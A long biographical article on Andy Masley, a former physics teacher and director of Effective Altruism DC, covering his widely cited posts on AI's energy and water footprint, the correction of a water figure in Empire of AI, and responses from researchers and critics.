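# Andy Masley: from physics teacher to director of Effective Altruism DC and writer on AI's environmental footprint

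## Education, physics teaching and Effective Altruism DC

Andy Masley (May-zlee) is an American writer who lives in Washington DC. He is best known for arguing that the water and electricity behind an ordinary chatbot question are too small to worry about. He made this argument in a January 2025 blog post, and in December 2026 he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* (2026), that AI models often bring up his name when someone asks them who "the AI water guy" is. He previously taught high school physics for seven years and then spent about four years running Effective Altruism DC (EA DC), a group for people in the city who follow the effective altruism movement. He no longer runs it, and by April 2026 he was writing full time on a grant from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy.

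Nearly everything on record about Masley's life before 2025 comes from him or from EA DC. He probably had a hand in EA DC's staff biography, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The closest to an independent source is Kyle Lucchese, a colleague who helped run the group, but his account covers only job titles.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out where money and careers do the most good, and then try to act on the answer. It rests on the claim that some ways of doing good are so much better than others that people have a strong reason to compare them. In an introduction that EA DC reprints on its website, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization within the movement, compares doing good with buying a laptop. Competition drives the worst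 laptop makers out of business, so even a careless buyer gets something decent, and a careful one gets something a bit better. Nothing similar weeds out bad ways of helping people, and 80,000 Hours thinks some approaches are 1,000 or even 10,000 percent better than others.

Effective altruism began with charities that save the most lives per dollar and later turned to careers as well. Masley writes in *What is effective altruism?* that the movement has settled on three areas as especially promising: global health and development, animal welfare, and existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He writes that most adherents are utilitarians, who judge an action by how much wellbeing or suffering results. Masley instead calls himself some form of Kantian contractualist (roughly, someone who asks which principles people could all agree to live by), though he still finds it useful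 to count consequences.

By late 2026 effective altruism had also become a political target. The US Department of War posted that its focus was "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, published in the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, Jamil (2026) replied that donors in the movement had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives.

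### Clark University and the physics classroom

Masley grew up in Webster, Massachusetts, and went to Clark University in nearby Worcester. He writes on his site that he majored in philosophy and physics there. EA DC's biography lists the same double major but does not name the college. He was still a student in 2013 and gives no graduation year.

He then taught high school physics for seven years, according to his own pages and EA DC's. His course was part of the International Baccalaureate (IB), a program that schools around the world offer in the last two years before university. He taught IB physics only at the standard level, not the higher one. He made an animated video lecture for each day of the two-year course and put the videos on YouTube. In *Video Lectures*, a page he wrote while still teaching, Masley explains that he animated the slides in Apple's Keynote, recorded and edited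 in Camtasia, and tried to cover what students needed "without any gimmicks or unnecessary visuals". His whole department played the videos in place of live lectures.

The collection now has 142 videos. Thirty cover lab reports and background mathematics, and the other 112 cover physics, with motion and forces the largest topic at 44 videos. The IB has since revised its syllabus. Masley rearranged the old videos to fit the new headings and warned that a few topics are missing and some inconsistencies may remain.

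He also says that his channel is the most popular one for this curriculum, though he is the only source for that claim. *OSC Physics*, a page of links for IB students, recommends "a great set of video lectures" by an ex-physics teacher called Andy, almost certainly him, but it also lists several competing channels and does not rank them. The recommendation is reasonable evidence that people outside his own school found the lectures useful, but it does not show which channel has the most viewers.

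In the advice he posts alongside the videos, Masley tells students that most learning happens in practice problems, because they don't notice what they have misunderstood about an equation until they try to use it. He thinks it is a tragedy that so many students leave physics with a list of unrelated formulas for momentum, energy and force, when all of them follow from a few ideas. Among the books he recommends is *Sustainable Energy – without the hot air*, the physicist David MacKay's attempt to settle arguments about energy with simple arithmetic. Masley calls it "a huge inspiration" as a model of science communication. MacKay's influence is easy to see in his later work. When Mounk asked him how much energy a chatbot question uses, he compared it to running a microwave for about a second.

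### From Singer and Parfit to a volunteer in Washington

In 2009 Masley watched a video of Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who argues that people in rich countries ought to give far more of their money to those in need. The video left him interested in global inequality and in consequentialism, the view that an action's results decide whether it is right. In 2013, while reading analytic ethics at college, he found *Reasons and Persons* by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He came across effective altruism soon afterwards, though he has forgotten exactly how. EA DC's shorter biography begins with Parfit in 2013 and leaves Singer out.

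For several years Masley followed effective altruism without taking part. In 2013 the movement mainly promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary, and he did not see himself doing that. He began giving to EA charities once he had a teacher's income. He also listened to the 80,000 Hours podcast and was glad to see the movement take up animal welfare and catastrophic risk. EA DC says he has pledged at least 10 percent of his income to effective charities. Masley says he gives 10 percent, half to a fund run by the charity evaluator GiveWell and half to animal welfare groups. No one has independently verified the donations, as is usual with private giving.

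Masley got involved through Washington's effective altruism community, which he says was "pretty silent" until an organizer brought many of its members together around 2020. He started going to events and, having time and energy to spare, volunteered to run some. The group eventually offered him a paid part-time job as director, and later a full-time one.

### What EA DC is and what its director did

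EA DC began in 2015 as a volunteer effort. In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which funds similar groups in other cities and countries, funded its events and a part-time organizer. Funding for full-time organizers followed in 2022, and the group incorporated as a nonprofit late that year. By October 2025 its newsletter had more than 1,000 subscribers. EA DC describes itself as one of the largest EA groups in the country, and Masley ranks Washington third in number of active effective altruists, after New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, but neither cites counts for other cities.

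The group takes almost no official positions, beyond serving vegan food at its events and avoiding needless luxuries. It tells newcomers that they don't need to agree with any particular EA idea. By Masley's account, the Centre gave few orders. He wrote that he and most of the city organizers he knew felt free to make their own decisions about their groups and how to present the ideas.

Masley describes the director's work as representing EA to the broader public and connecting new members to each other and to jobs. The group held monthly public events and regular meetups for people interested in a particular cause, such as animal welfare or biosecurity. After filling in a welcome form, newcomers with any level of experience could book a one-to-one call about careers or donations. The newsletter carried job postings. Volunteers did much of the work, so the group had to recruit and retain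 them. Organizers also handled complaints. The group's October 2024 code of conduct listed email addresses for Masley and his colleague Arthur Wright so that people could raise concerns, and the directors read submissions to an anonymous form.

It is hard to judge how much good this did. EA DC says it has helped members into careers in every major EA cause area, but it doesn't say how many. The question matters because a city group spends the movement's money on the movement itself. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes this pattern in general, complaining that the circle of concern increasingly ends at other effective altruists. The usual defense is that a group like EA DC justifies its cost if it moves even a few people into much more useful work or persuades them to give. That may well be true, but outsiders can't tell without figures for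 placements or donations.

The one long account from a member is an anonymous answer to a survey about the group's impact, which Lucchese posted on the movement's online forum. The writer called the organizers, including Masley, "warm and welcoming" and thought they had dealt well with a man who kept making advances to a woman he had met at an EA event. But the writer would have paid about a third of their net worth to undo their involvement in EA. They had joined a DC reading group and a fellowship run by the Centre in 2020, come to believe that the movement needed them, and left a career they loved working with children. Their new career went badly, and they could not return to the old one. They blamed 80,000 Hours and the Centre as much as EA DC, and complained that organizers have an incentive to count career changes as successes.

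This is a single reply from someone who chose to tell a story of harm, so it can't show how often such things happen. EA DC's policy was not to pressure members into changing jobs. But the writer mentions no orders, only being moved by arguments and by people they admired, and a rule against pressure does little about that.

Masley has since distinguished the ideas of effective altruism from the people who hold them. In *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms* (October 2026), he wrote that he helped build the Washington network but never assumes that someone he meets is trustworthy because they are into EA. He would like people to stop describing the movement as a "community", though he spent four years organizing one. He still advocates the ideas, which he says have mattered to him since he was a teenager.

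### Titles and dates

Masley at first shared the top job with Lucchese, whose undated profile on the forum describes the two as co-directors. By May 2024 the profile described Masley as executive director and Lucchese only as helping to run the group. The undated version is probably the earlier one, since EA DC's later biography of Masley, which gives his title as executive director, describes him as going from teaching to "co-directing EA DC full-time". He was still executive director in October 2025. By then the staff page no longer included Lucchese and listed only one other employee, Wright, as head of community.

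Masley has not published start and end dates for any of his jobs. News outlets still called him the director in December 2025, and by April 2026 his own site described the post as a former job. He says he ran the network for four years, so if he left between those dates, he started between about December 2021 and April 2022. This fits the Centre's funding, which paid for a part-time organizer in 2021 and full-time ones in 2022. It is unclear whether his four years include the part-time period. If they do not, he was on the payroll somewhat earlier.

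Seven years of teaching before that would have lasted from about 2014 or 2015 to 2021 or 2022, perhaps overlapping at the end with part-time work for EA DC. This is consistent with his having been in college in 2013, but fits less well with his statement, on the site as of April 2026, that he had lived in Washington for ten years, which would mean he arrived around 2016. He may have taught somewhere else first, or "ten years" may be a round number.

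Masley's own pages don't give the month he left EA DC, and news outlets' descriptions of him don't narrow it down, since journalists may keep using an old title. Wright was the senior colleague who remained, but no available source names him or anyone else as the next director.

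## How he came to write about AI and the environment in 2025

### The Weird Turn Pro

While he ran EA DC, Masley kept a blog called The Weird Turn Pro on the newsletter platform Substack. The name comes from the journalist Hunter S. Thompson's line "When the going gets weird, the weird turn pro." In Bateman and Masley's *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (2026), a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he recalled having about 50 loyal readers at the start of 2025, most of them friends.

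On an old page about his blog, Masley listed animal welfare, AI, political liberalism, philosophy of mind, theology, friendship and book reviews among his topics. He also expected to write a lot about effective altruism, since he spent so much of his working time on it. He did not list climate or energy, though he later became known for writing about AI's environmental footprint and, by his own account, had followed climate change for some 15 years.

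The same page lists his reasons for writing in public. He agreed with the programmer and investor Paul Graham that people who have never written about a subject don't have fully formed ideas about it, and he found that writing even one essay made him permanently better at talking about its topic. He had also met a lot of people he liked by posting on Twitter and Medium. Finally, he wanted clear summaries of ideas to share with friends, which he often didn't have.

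### The parties and the January 2025 post

The post that changed the blog, *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* (January 2025), was a summary of this kind. Masley wrote that he had mentioned using ChatGPT at his last few parties, and each time a stranger had objected. He paraphrased the objection as "Don't you know how terrible that is for the planet?" He kept running into such claims, couldn't find a good summary of why they were wrong, and decided to write one.

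He gave Bateman a fuller account in July 2026. When he asked people at parties what they thought AI's environmental impact was, they often said that a prompt (one message to a chatbot) used ten times as much energy as a Google search. He thought ten Google searches was a tiny amount, but saying so didn't persuade people, and they asked why he was defending the technology. He assumed someone had already written an article putting the numbers in context, and he went looking for it. The first piece he remembers reading reported that ChatGPT was using more than twice as much energy as one person. That would be very little for an app with 300 million daily users, the figure he used in his post.

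The later retellings mostly agree with the post. The party story was already in a copy from around the middle of 2025, so he didn't make it up for interviewers once he was well known. Pirate Wires (2025), a technology and politics publication that interviewed him that December, tells it slightly out of order. In its version, he goes from the parties to finding misleading newspaper statistics about water use by data centers (the buildings full of computers that run online services, including AI models), "so he wrote about it". The January post discussed water and data centers, but it was mainly about whether one person should feel bad about using a chatbot. He made his long arguments about data centers months later.

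He kept the post's claim narrow. He left out copyright, chatbot errors and the dangers of advanced AI, and warned that generating video seemed to use far more energy than generating text. He also wrote that he did not want to raise the status of AI companies, since a lot of his job was "making people worry more about AI in other areas".

The post was out by January 23, when the screenwriter John August linked to it. In *More on AI environmental costs*, August (2025) called it a much more useful comparison than the one he had linked to before, and reproduced a chart comparing the water used for a ChatGPT question with the water used for a hamburger and the water lost to leaking pipes. Masley says the post was "really blowing up online" within a day or two. He thinks the hosts of Hard Fork, the New York Times technology podcast, used it in an argument on their show almost immediately.

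### His method

By October, Masley was telling readers that the whole series repeated a few simple points in different situations. He listed them in *A few meta points on my posts on AI and the environment* (Masley, 2025). The two main ones are that a person's chatbot use should be compared with everything else that person does, and that AI as a whole should be compared with other industries.

The first rule is his answer to the Google search statistic. He points out that a digital clock uses about a million times as much power as an analog watch, yet nobody thinks buying the clock harms the climate, because both use almost no power. By his current figures, a prompt causes about 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, roughly 1/150,000 of what an average American emits in a day. The second rule keeps people from comparing industrial use with individual use. It would be silly, for example,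 to compare the huge amount of power needed to make all the world's iPhones with one person's flights.

These rules apply to different questions. The first settles fairly well whether someone should stop using ChatGPT for the climate's sake. It can't show whether a town should want a data center or whether a grid can supply one, because the small footprint of each prompt adds up when hundreds of millions of people send them. Masley knew this in January but hadn't yet looked closely at the total.

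Masley credits part of his method to his old job teaching physics. He told Pirate Wires that it helped a lot to be able to explain how big a watt-hour (Wh) is, which is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. He says the posts mostly need high school mathematics and physics. He thought the news coverage lacked what he called "the simple David MacKay move" in *A pause (for now) on AI and the environment posts*, after the physicist whose book he recommended to his students. MacKay would convert a large total into an amount per person or per day, so that readers could compare it with something familiar.

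He also had help from chatbots, which compiled long lists of sources and then double-checked them. AI and the environment was one of the first subjects he could research quickly this way. He wrote that it felt like having "a whole team of researchers" and credited the chatbots with much of the blog's success. In the January post he linked to ChatGPT's explanations of how companies train AI models and why data centers need water. He estimated there that he asked chatbots about eight questions a day, and by October he was using them at least hourly.

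So he was defending a tool that he relied on to write the defense, and he is open about this. He listed four things that would change his mind about AI and the environment: evidence that using AI raises a person's footprint, that data centers use far too much for the number of people they serve, that regulation and pricing couldn't easily fix the local problems some of them cause, or that AI isn't worth the energy and water it takes. He said he was least likely to change his mind on the last one. Readers who doubt that chatbots are useful can still check his arithmetic, since he links to his sources.

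### The cheat sheet and the log of errors

Masley became an environmental blogger gradually. His *Sitemap* (2025), which lists the year's posts in order, has eight entries between the January post and its April sequel, most of them about other things, including AI art, philosophy and factory-farmed pigs. The sequel, *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment - a cheat sheet*, lists replies by objection so that readers can skip to the one they have just heard. He wrote in it that he was "not an authority on AI and energy use" and deferred to experts where they agreed. The programmer Simon Willison linked to it on April 29. In *A cheat sheet for why using ChatGPT is not bad*, Willison (2025) called it by far the most convincing rebuttal he had seen.

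He then replied to his critics in *Replies to criticisms of my posts on ChatGPT & the environment*, where he conceded that the energy data were "pretty shockingly murky and unclear", according to a copy on neonvagabond.xyz. He used the common estimates because the people calling ChatGPT terrible for the environment were using them too. On May 15 he published *Things I got wrong in my ChatGPT/environment posts* (2025), a public log of his mistakes that he said he would keep adding to.

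The clearest entry is about training, the one-time computation that produces a model. Masley put the energy for training GPT-4, the OpenAI model he used for his estimates, at 50 gigawatt-hours, or 50 billion watt-hours (Wh). To find each prompt's share, he divided that by the number of prompts the model had answered. He first guessed 200 billion prompts, which gives 0.25 Wh each, though he wrote 0.3. He assumed that answering a prompt took 3 Wh, so training raised the total to 3.3 Wh, an increase of about 10 percent.

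A better estimate put the number of ChatGPT prompts at only 50 billion. The same 50 billion Wh is then 1 Wh per prompt, and the total rises to 4 Wh, an increase of a third. He called the change significant but said it didn't make him reconsider using chatbots. That seems right, since the total went from enough energy to run a 1,000-watt microwave for about 12 seconds to enough for about 14. He added that other apps also ran on GPT-4, and that counting their prompts could bring the number back to 200 billion or more.

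A much bigger revision went the other way. Newer estimates put the energy for answering an average prompt at around 0.3 Wh, a tenth of what Masley had assumed in his first post, so that post had made his case look weaker than it was. He adopted the new figure, and Willison was using nearly the same one, 0.34 Wh, that November.

With the lower figure, though, training makes up a larger share of the total. Adding the old 1 Wh for training to 0.3 Wh would give 1.3 Wh, most of it training. Masley now instead takes training to be about 40 percent of the energy that AI uses in data centers, which works out at around 0.2 Wh for each 0.3 Wh prompt, and says this roughly doubles a prompt's carbon footprint. The old training figure is five times the new one. Neither is precise, but even 1.3 Wh would run a microwave for less than five seconds, so his conclusion holds either way.

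In the log's two other entries, he recorded changes to his claims about water and energy. He had become much less sure how much water ChatGPT used, because the studies he relied on were of GPT-3, an older model. He kept their range of 10 to 50 milliliters per prompt but warned that it could be off by a factor of ten. He also deleted a passage comparing an hour of hard thinking to about 200 ChatGPT searches because the data were too poor to support it.

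Masley has since revised the January post, rewriting its figures around 0.3 Wh and removing the per-prompt training sum. An older copy on neonvagabond.xyz uses 3 Wh, but it isn't the original either, because its main text already has the corrected total of 4 Wh while one caption still has 3.3. Readers who follow the note at the top of the current version, and assume that ChatGPT is ten times as efficient as the post says, would apply the correction twice, because the main energy figure has already been lowered. On his index of the series, Masley describes much of the January post's data as outdated and sends readers to the cheat sheet for numbers. The cheat sheet has changed too, since it now uses 0.3 Wh and he was still using 3 Wh when he wrote the May log.

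### From prompts to data centers

Masley told Bateman that he was at first "pretty deferential" about data centers. He assumed they were probably as damaging as people said, because he didn't think everyone could be wrong about that too. The older copy of the January post supports his account. He wrote there that AI's energy use was "going to be a massive problem over the next 5 years", but argued that chatbots were a small part of it. The current version replaces that sentence with a passage on how efficient data centers are.

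He says he began looking into data centers around April or May. The coverage reminded him of the coverage of prompts, with reporters giving totals in millions of gallons or in gigawatts without comparing them to anything. He began writing about this on his blog a few months later. A dated list from early September shows that Masley (2025) published eight posts in August, six of them about AI's footprint or closely related questions. In one, he responded to the British government's suggestion that people delete old emails and photos to save water. He estimated that people would have to delete hundreds of billions of emails to save as much water as fixing a toilet. He published "Data centers don't harm water access at all, anywhere" on August 26. That post is missing from the later *Sitemap*, so he may have deleted it or merged it into something else.

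In September and early October he wrote more, about electricity prices, what a data center is, and videos about water by the media company More Perfect Union. On October 11 he published *The AI water issue is fake* (2025), which remains his main statement on the subject. He granted that data centers need careful planning, like any other industry that uses water, and pointed out that an electric car factory might use as much. Willison linked to it a week later and quoted its main figures. All American data centers, most of them serving the ordinary internet, used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023. The country consumed about 132 billion gallons a day, so the data centers' share was roughly 0.2 percent.

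Here he applies the second of his two rules, and the result is good evidence against the idea that data centers are draining the country's water. But a national average doesn't show how one large data center affects a small or dry water system, so someone has to study that locally.

By the end of the year he was also pointing to the belief's effects on institutions. In Cognitive Revolution's *AI's Energy & Water Demands*, a podcast interview from December, he described a large educational institution where staff wanted to pay for chatbot access for low-income students but met so much opposition on environmental grounds that they couldn't. He said that by the same logic, the institution shouldn't buy students books. He had promised not to name the institution, so readers can't check the story.

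### Audience and the X account

In mid-October Masley wrote that the January post and the cheat sheet each had 100,000 views, more than any of his other long pieces. Three of the top five image results for "ChatGPT and environment" came from his blog. When he announced his pause later that autumn, he put the two posts' combined total at 230,000 reads. These are his own counts, and they may include views that lasted only a few seconds.

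The latest published count is from Pirate Wires, which reported on December 18 that Masley had 5,200 subscribers, up from "roughly 0". His current About page gives no number, but says the total has risen in more or less a straight line since his first article on AI and the environment. The gap between 5,200 subscribers and 230,000 reads suggests that most people reached the two posts through a link and didn't subscribe.

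He also posts often on X as @AndyMasley. His blog essays can run to tens of pages, partly because he expects critics to criticize him for anything he leaves out. Readers of the January post complained that he had conveniently ignored training, even though the post had a labeled section on it. On X, he replies to new articles while people are still sharing them. He wrote that such a post took him about ten minutes to research and type, and that roughly once a month one reached a large audience. He could work that fast because he felt his essays had already dealt with whatever the new article got wrong.

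### The pause and the error bounty

That ease was one of his reasons for stopping. The post announcing the pause is undated, but the *Sitemap* lists it three places after his October 15 post, so he probably published it in late October or November. He had already told readers on October 15 that the environment wasn't the most important problem and that his focus on it was temporary.

Masley wrote that he was burned out. As a teacher, he had heard the word "physics" so many times a day that it became painful, and now typing "data center" felt the same. He was mostly answering one article after another by repeating that AI "doesn't use that much water tho". He also thought the public was getting better at the subject. More people had stopped worrying about their own prompts and were asking how AI would affect the grid, local electricity prices and air pollution. He considered these the right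 objections, but felt he didn't have time to do justice to some of them, especially household electricity prices.

His last reasons came from effective altruism. He wrote that people easily get attached to whatever good they happen to be doing and miss the chance to do much more elsewhere. He wanted to work out how seriously to take the case that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, and to learn more about AI policy in Washington and about China. He also had big projects at work and articles on AI and the environment due to appear in other outlets. He encouraged others to take over the topic, preferably on YouTube, where he thought they could change the most minds.

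In the same post he offered $50 to anyone who found a mistake that invalidated one of his core arguments, either a number he had misreported or a source that most legitimate sources contradict. For example, he would pay if he had written that a typical prompt uses 0.3 Wh and the true figure was 300 Wh. He excluded errors in the last decimal place, claims that were right when he made them, disagreements about what counts as "using" water, and the rough calculations behind the graphs in his first post. He promised to list any successful corrections on a "wall of shame", and he has since raised the reward to $300.

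The offer gives critics a reason to check his numbers, which few other bloggers give their critics. But Masley decides who wins, and the rules cover only facts and sources, so someone who accepts every number but thinks he chose the wrong comparison can't win. Even reporting his mistake about GPT-4's prompts, which made his training figure several times too low, would probably have earned nothing, because his conclusion still held.

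He still wrote about the subject during the pause. At least three of the next eleven entries in the *Sitemap* are about data centers or the environmental cost of AI, including a short summary of his argument about ChatGPT. He then returned fully to the subject with a post on the water figures in the bestselling book *Empire of AI*.

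## What journalists, experts and critics made of his work

### Early checks by Willison and Ritchie

Simon Willison's praise for the cheat sheet in April 2025 helped it spread, though he wrote in the same post that he had never felt confident enough in his understanding of environmental issues to push back himself. Within days, Hannah Ritchie came to the same conclusion as Masley in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* She is head of research at Our World in Data, a website of global statistics, and a senior researcher at Oxford. Willison (2025) wrote that the cheat sheet had inspired her article and that she had "a lot more credibility in this area than Andy or myself".

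Ritchie usually works out such numbers from scratch, but this time she checked Masley's assumptions, found that many were ones she would have used, and sent readers to his posts for the details. She added figures for Britain. At 3 Wh a question, someone who asks ChatGPT ten questions a day uses about 0.2 percent of the average Briton's share of the country's electricity. Over a year, that adds about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or 0.16 percent, to their footprint. She admitted that she had once felt a bit guilty about using AI but had stopped worrying.

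Ritchie reviewed Masley's reasoning more than she independently tested it. Both started from the same 3 Wh rule of thumb, and neither could see the companies' own data. Ritchie suspected that the figure was about ten times too high, and thought it crazy that outsiders were still arguing over the order of magnitude. An overestimate would only strengthen Masley's argument, so her endorsement holds up well for personal use. She did not extend it to the whole industry. She wrote that AI's total energy demand was a problem, even if only on the scale of other things that have to go electric, such as cars and heating.

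### The error in Empire of AI

Journalists began to notice Masley in November 2025, when he was supposed to be taking a break from the subject. He told Bateman that he read *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, because people who accepted his case about the United States often worried about poorer countries instead, and usually cited the book. That month, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, he went through its passages on water and picked out Hao's claim about a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. She had written that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as all the residents.

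Masley checked this with simple division. Hao's endnote gave the town's 2019 consumption as 5,097,946 liters, which is about 0.16 liters a day for each of 88,000 people, less than a glass. By his figures, an adult needs at least two liters a day to stay alive, and the average Chilean gets 180 from the public supply. He guessed that the number was actually in cubic meters, which are 1,000 liters each.

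Hao replied in the comments that the number came from the local water utility's answer to a freedom of information request. It had seemed strange to her too, and before publication a Chilean colleague had asked the utility whether it meant cubic meters. The utility didn't answer, but other Chilean journalists and organizations vouched for the figure, so she used it. Her colleague then went back to the utility, and Masley turned out to be right. Hao acknowledged the mistake on Twitter that month and thanked him. On December 17, Hao (2025) published a formal correction, thanked him again, and took full responsibility.

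Masley's headline number was larger than 1,000 because he thought Hao had made a second mistake. Google's filing listed 169 liters per second, which Hao multiplied by the number of seconds in a year. But that was the most the data center could draw, and Masley argued that data centers rarely come close to their maximum. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, have a permit for the same amount and use about a fifth of it. On that basis, he estimated that the Chilean data center would add 3 percent to the demand on a water system serving 650,000 people. Three percent of 650,000 is 19,500 people, or 0.22 times the population of Cerrillos, and 1,000 divided by 0.22 is about 4,500.

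| Version | Data center, per year | Cerrillos, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao's book as first published | 5.33 billion liters | 5.1 million liters | 1,045 |
| Hao's correction | 5.33 billion liters | 5.1 billion liters | 1.045 |
| Masley's estimate | Use of 19,500 people | Use of 88,000 people | 0.22 |

He also mistakenly converted a million gallons a day into 1.77 billion liters a year instead of about 1.38 billion. Correcting this lowers his figure from 0.22 to 0.19, which slightly helps his case.

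The factor of 4,500 therefore combines a mistake with a judgment call. The mistake, which nobody now disputes, accounts for a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of four or five depends on whether to discount the data center's maximum water use when estimating its actual use. Hao chose not to, partly because scientists don't agree on what discount to use for a data center that doesn't exist yet. She also pointed out that companies can ask for more water later. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon asked to raise the limit at three existing data centers by 48 percent. Her corrected sentence says that the data center "could use" more water than the population of Cerrillos.

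That is why WIRED's article on the correction could still describe a facility requesting more than 100 percent of the water the residents use. Google did request that much, though it probably would have used far less. Masley's figure of 0.22 is a reasonable guess, but it is based on a single site in another country. It can't be checked against actual use, because Google halted the project in 2024 after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer.

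Hao also corrected her statement that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. In the study she cited, that was the amount withdrawn from rivers, lakes and wells, most of which goes back, with only about a tenth evaporating. Masley had also pointed out this error, and the day after her correction he added a note to his post commending her for how directly she had dealt with him. When he retold the story to Bateman the following July, he said that something like 97 percent of the water returned to its source, though his post had said 90 percent.

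Hao wasn't persuaded by the rest of Masley's criticisms, most of which she put down to philosophical differences. Some of them are weaker. Her book cites an Associated Press report that Microsoft's data centers in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons in one month, or 6 percent of the local district's water. Masley replied that 14 acres of Iowa corn need about as much. But farmers don't generally water corn from a town's treated supply, so the 6 percent figure is more useful to someone running the water district than the corn comparison is.

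### WIRED's experts and local water

Molly Taft wrote the WIRED article in December 2025, and Undark republished it. Masley told her that he wasn't an expert but "just some guy" interested in how the media handled the topic. By then Matt Yglesias and Noah Smith, two writers with large followings, had linked to his main post on water. Taft agreed that other industries use much more water than AI, and she could see his point when she thought about the golf courses in the Arizona desert. The experts she interviewed agreed that people often misunderstand how data centers use water, and that in many places the risk is smaller than the public thinks.

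Two researchers objected to dismissing concerns about AI's water use altogether. Fengqi You, a professor of energy systems engineering at Cornell, said that water was not a nationwide crisis but that AI data centers would be "a big problem" in places already short of it. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher who coauthored a paper on AI and water with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, said that people tend to exaggerate the environmental effects of computers, but that nobody can declare in advance that water is never an issue, because that depends on each facility's design and situation.

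This undermines Masley's title more than his argument. In the current text of *The AI water issue is fake*, he acknowledges that a single data center may strain a town's water supply, much as a factory might. He told Bateman in July 2026 that a few data centers do use very large fractions of a region's water, which can be a problem, but that they still behave much like other industries. He wants people to consider what a city planner would, such as the share of the region's water a data center uses and what the town gets in return. His example is Loudoun County, Virginia, where by his figures data centers use about 10 percent of the water and bring in about $1.3 billion a year, roughly half the county's tax base. He knew of only one place, in Georgia, where data centers had raised residents' water bills.

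Newer research partly supports You and Koomey. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (Talukder, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) mapped 4,147 American data centers and found that nearly 75 percent are in places with at least one month of elevated water stress a year. That is a lot of exposure, but the figure doesn't measure how much harm the data centers do. The same places also have farms, factories and golf courses, and a data center there may use hardly any water for cooling.

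In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) agree with Masley that data centers' yearly water totals are modest. Even in 2030, at 2024 rates of water use, data centers would account for only 0.6 to 1.1 percent of what public water systems withdraw. The harder problem they raise for Masley is peak demand, because cooling needs the most water on the hottest days. A data center's peak day often reaches six times its average and sometimes more than ten times, and a utility has to build pipes and treatment plants for that peak. Han and colleagues estimate that at 2024 rates data centers would need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity through 2030, compared with New York City's average total supply of about 1,000 million. In Newton County, Georgia, where one new data center asked for 6 million gallons a day, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't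 have the water".

In the argument over Cerrillos, Masley is right that a permit's maximum is a bad guide to how much water a data center will use in a year. But it is a much better guide to whether the local system can cope in a heat wave, and his annual comparisons leave that out. The two studies are not independent of each other, because Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, worked on both. He also worked on the study behind Hao's worldwide estimate.

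Koomey is closer to Masley on what to count as a data center's water use. He told Taft he was increasingly convinced that the total shouldn't include water used to generate the data center's electricity, because people don't usually count that water for other industries. The choice greatly affects the total. Guidi and Dominici (2026) estimate in *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* that 472 large data centers consume about 300 billion liters a year, only a quarter of it at the buildings themselves.

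Masley particularly objects to counting water that evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, which he says makes up two thirds of the total in studies like the one Hao used. Guidi and Dominici acknowledge that researchers dispute the practice, and they calculated their total with and without the reservoirs. Leaving the reservoirs out lowers the total by about a third. Masley's objection to the method is fair, but the effect in this study is about half as large as he suggested.

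### Podcasts

Masley was a guest on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork on December 12, 2025. The episode, Hard Fork's *Australia Kicks Kids Off Social Media* (2025), included a segment called "Is the A.I. Water Issue Fake?", and Hard Fork put his post on its reading list. He appeared on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast in July 2026. Its description of the episode with Bateman and Masley calls him "the most influential debunker of data center myths". That is a strong claim from a respected institution, but it comes from a blurb for an episode he appears in, and Carnegie notes on the same page that it takes no institutional positions on policy. He was also a guest on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication about law and national security. Frazier and Rozenshtein, in *Scaling Laws All Things Data Centers with Andy Masley*, described his targets more cautiously, as "what he sees as misleading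 claims".

This coverage shows that producers and editors think Masley is worth hearing, but it is poor evidence that he is right. Podcast hosts rarely redo a guest's calculations, and a guest who says that everyone is wrong about AI and water makes a good episode even if the claim is mistaken. Taft and Bateman both discussed the Hao correction, so their coverage doesn't amount to two separate confirmations. Ritchie's article and the correction itself are stronger evidence, because Ritchie could have found Masley's assumptions unreasonable and the Chilean utility could have said that it did mean liters.

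### The backlash

While Masley's audience grew, public opinion turned against data centers. In August 2025, a poll by the news site Heatmap found registered voters evenly split on having one built near them. By May 2026, 21 percent were in favor and 71 percent opposed. Commentators argued that summer about the cause. Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) reported a debate over whether the industry just had a communications problem, and described data centers as a stand-in for larger anxieties about AI, jobs and inequality.

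In *I think the data center backlash is mostly about data centers* (August 2026), Masley argued that opponents mostly mean what they say. If voters were lashing out at big tech, he wrote, they would dislike the companies too, yet only 5 percent of Americans strongly disapprove of Google and 8 percent of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular buildings in the polls. If the real target were AI, opponents would bring it up, but when Gallup asked them in May to explain their opposition in their own words, only somewhere between 14 and 27 percent did. He blamed the backlash on years of news stories that gave large numbers for water and power without context. He also warned readers that this explanation would be very convenient for him, since he has spent so long correcting those numbers.

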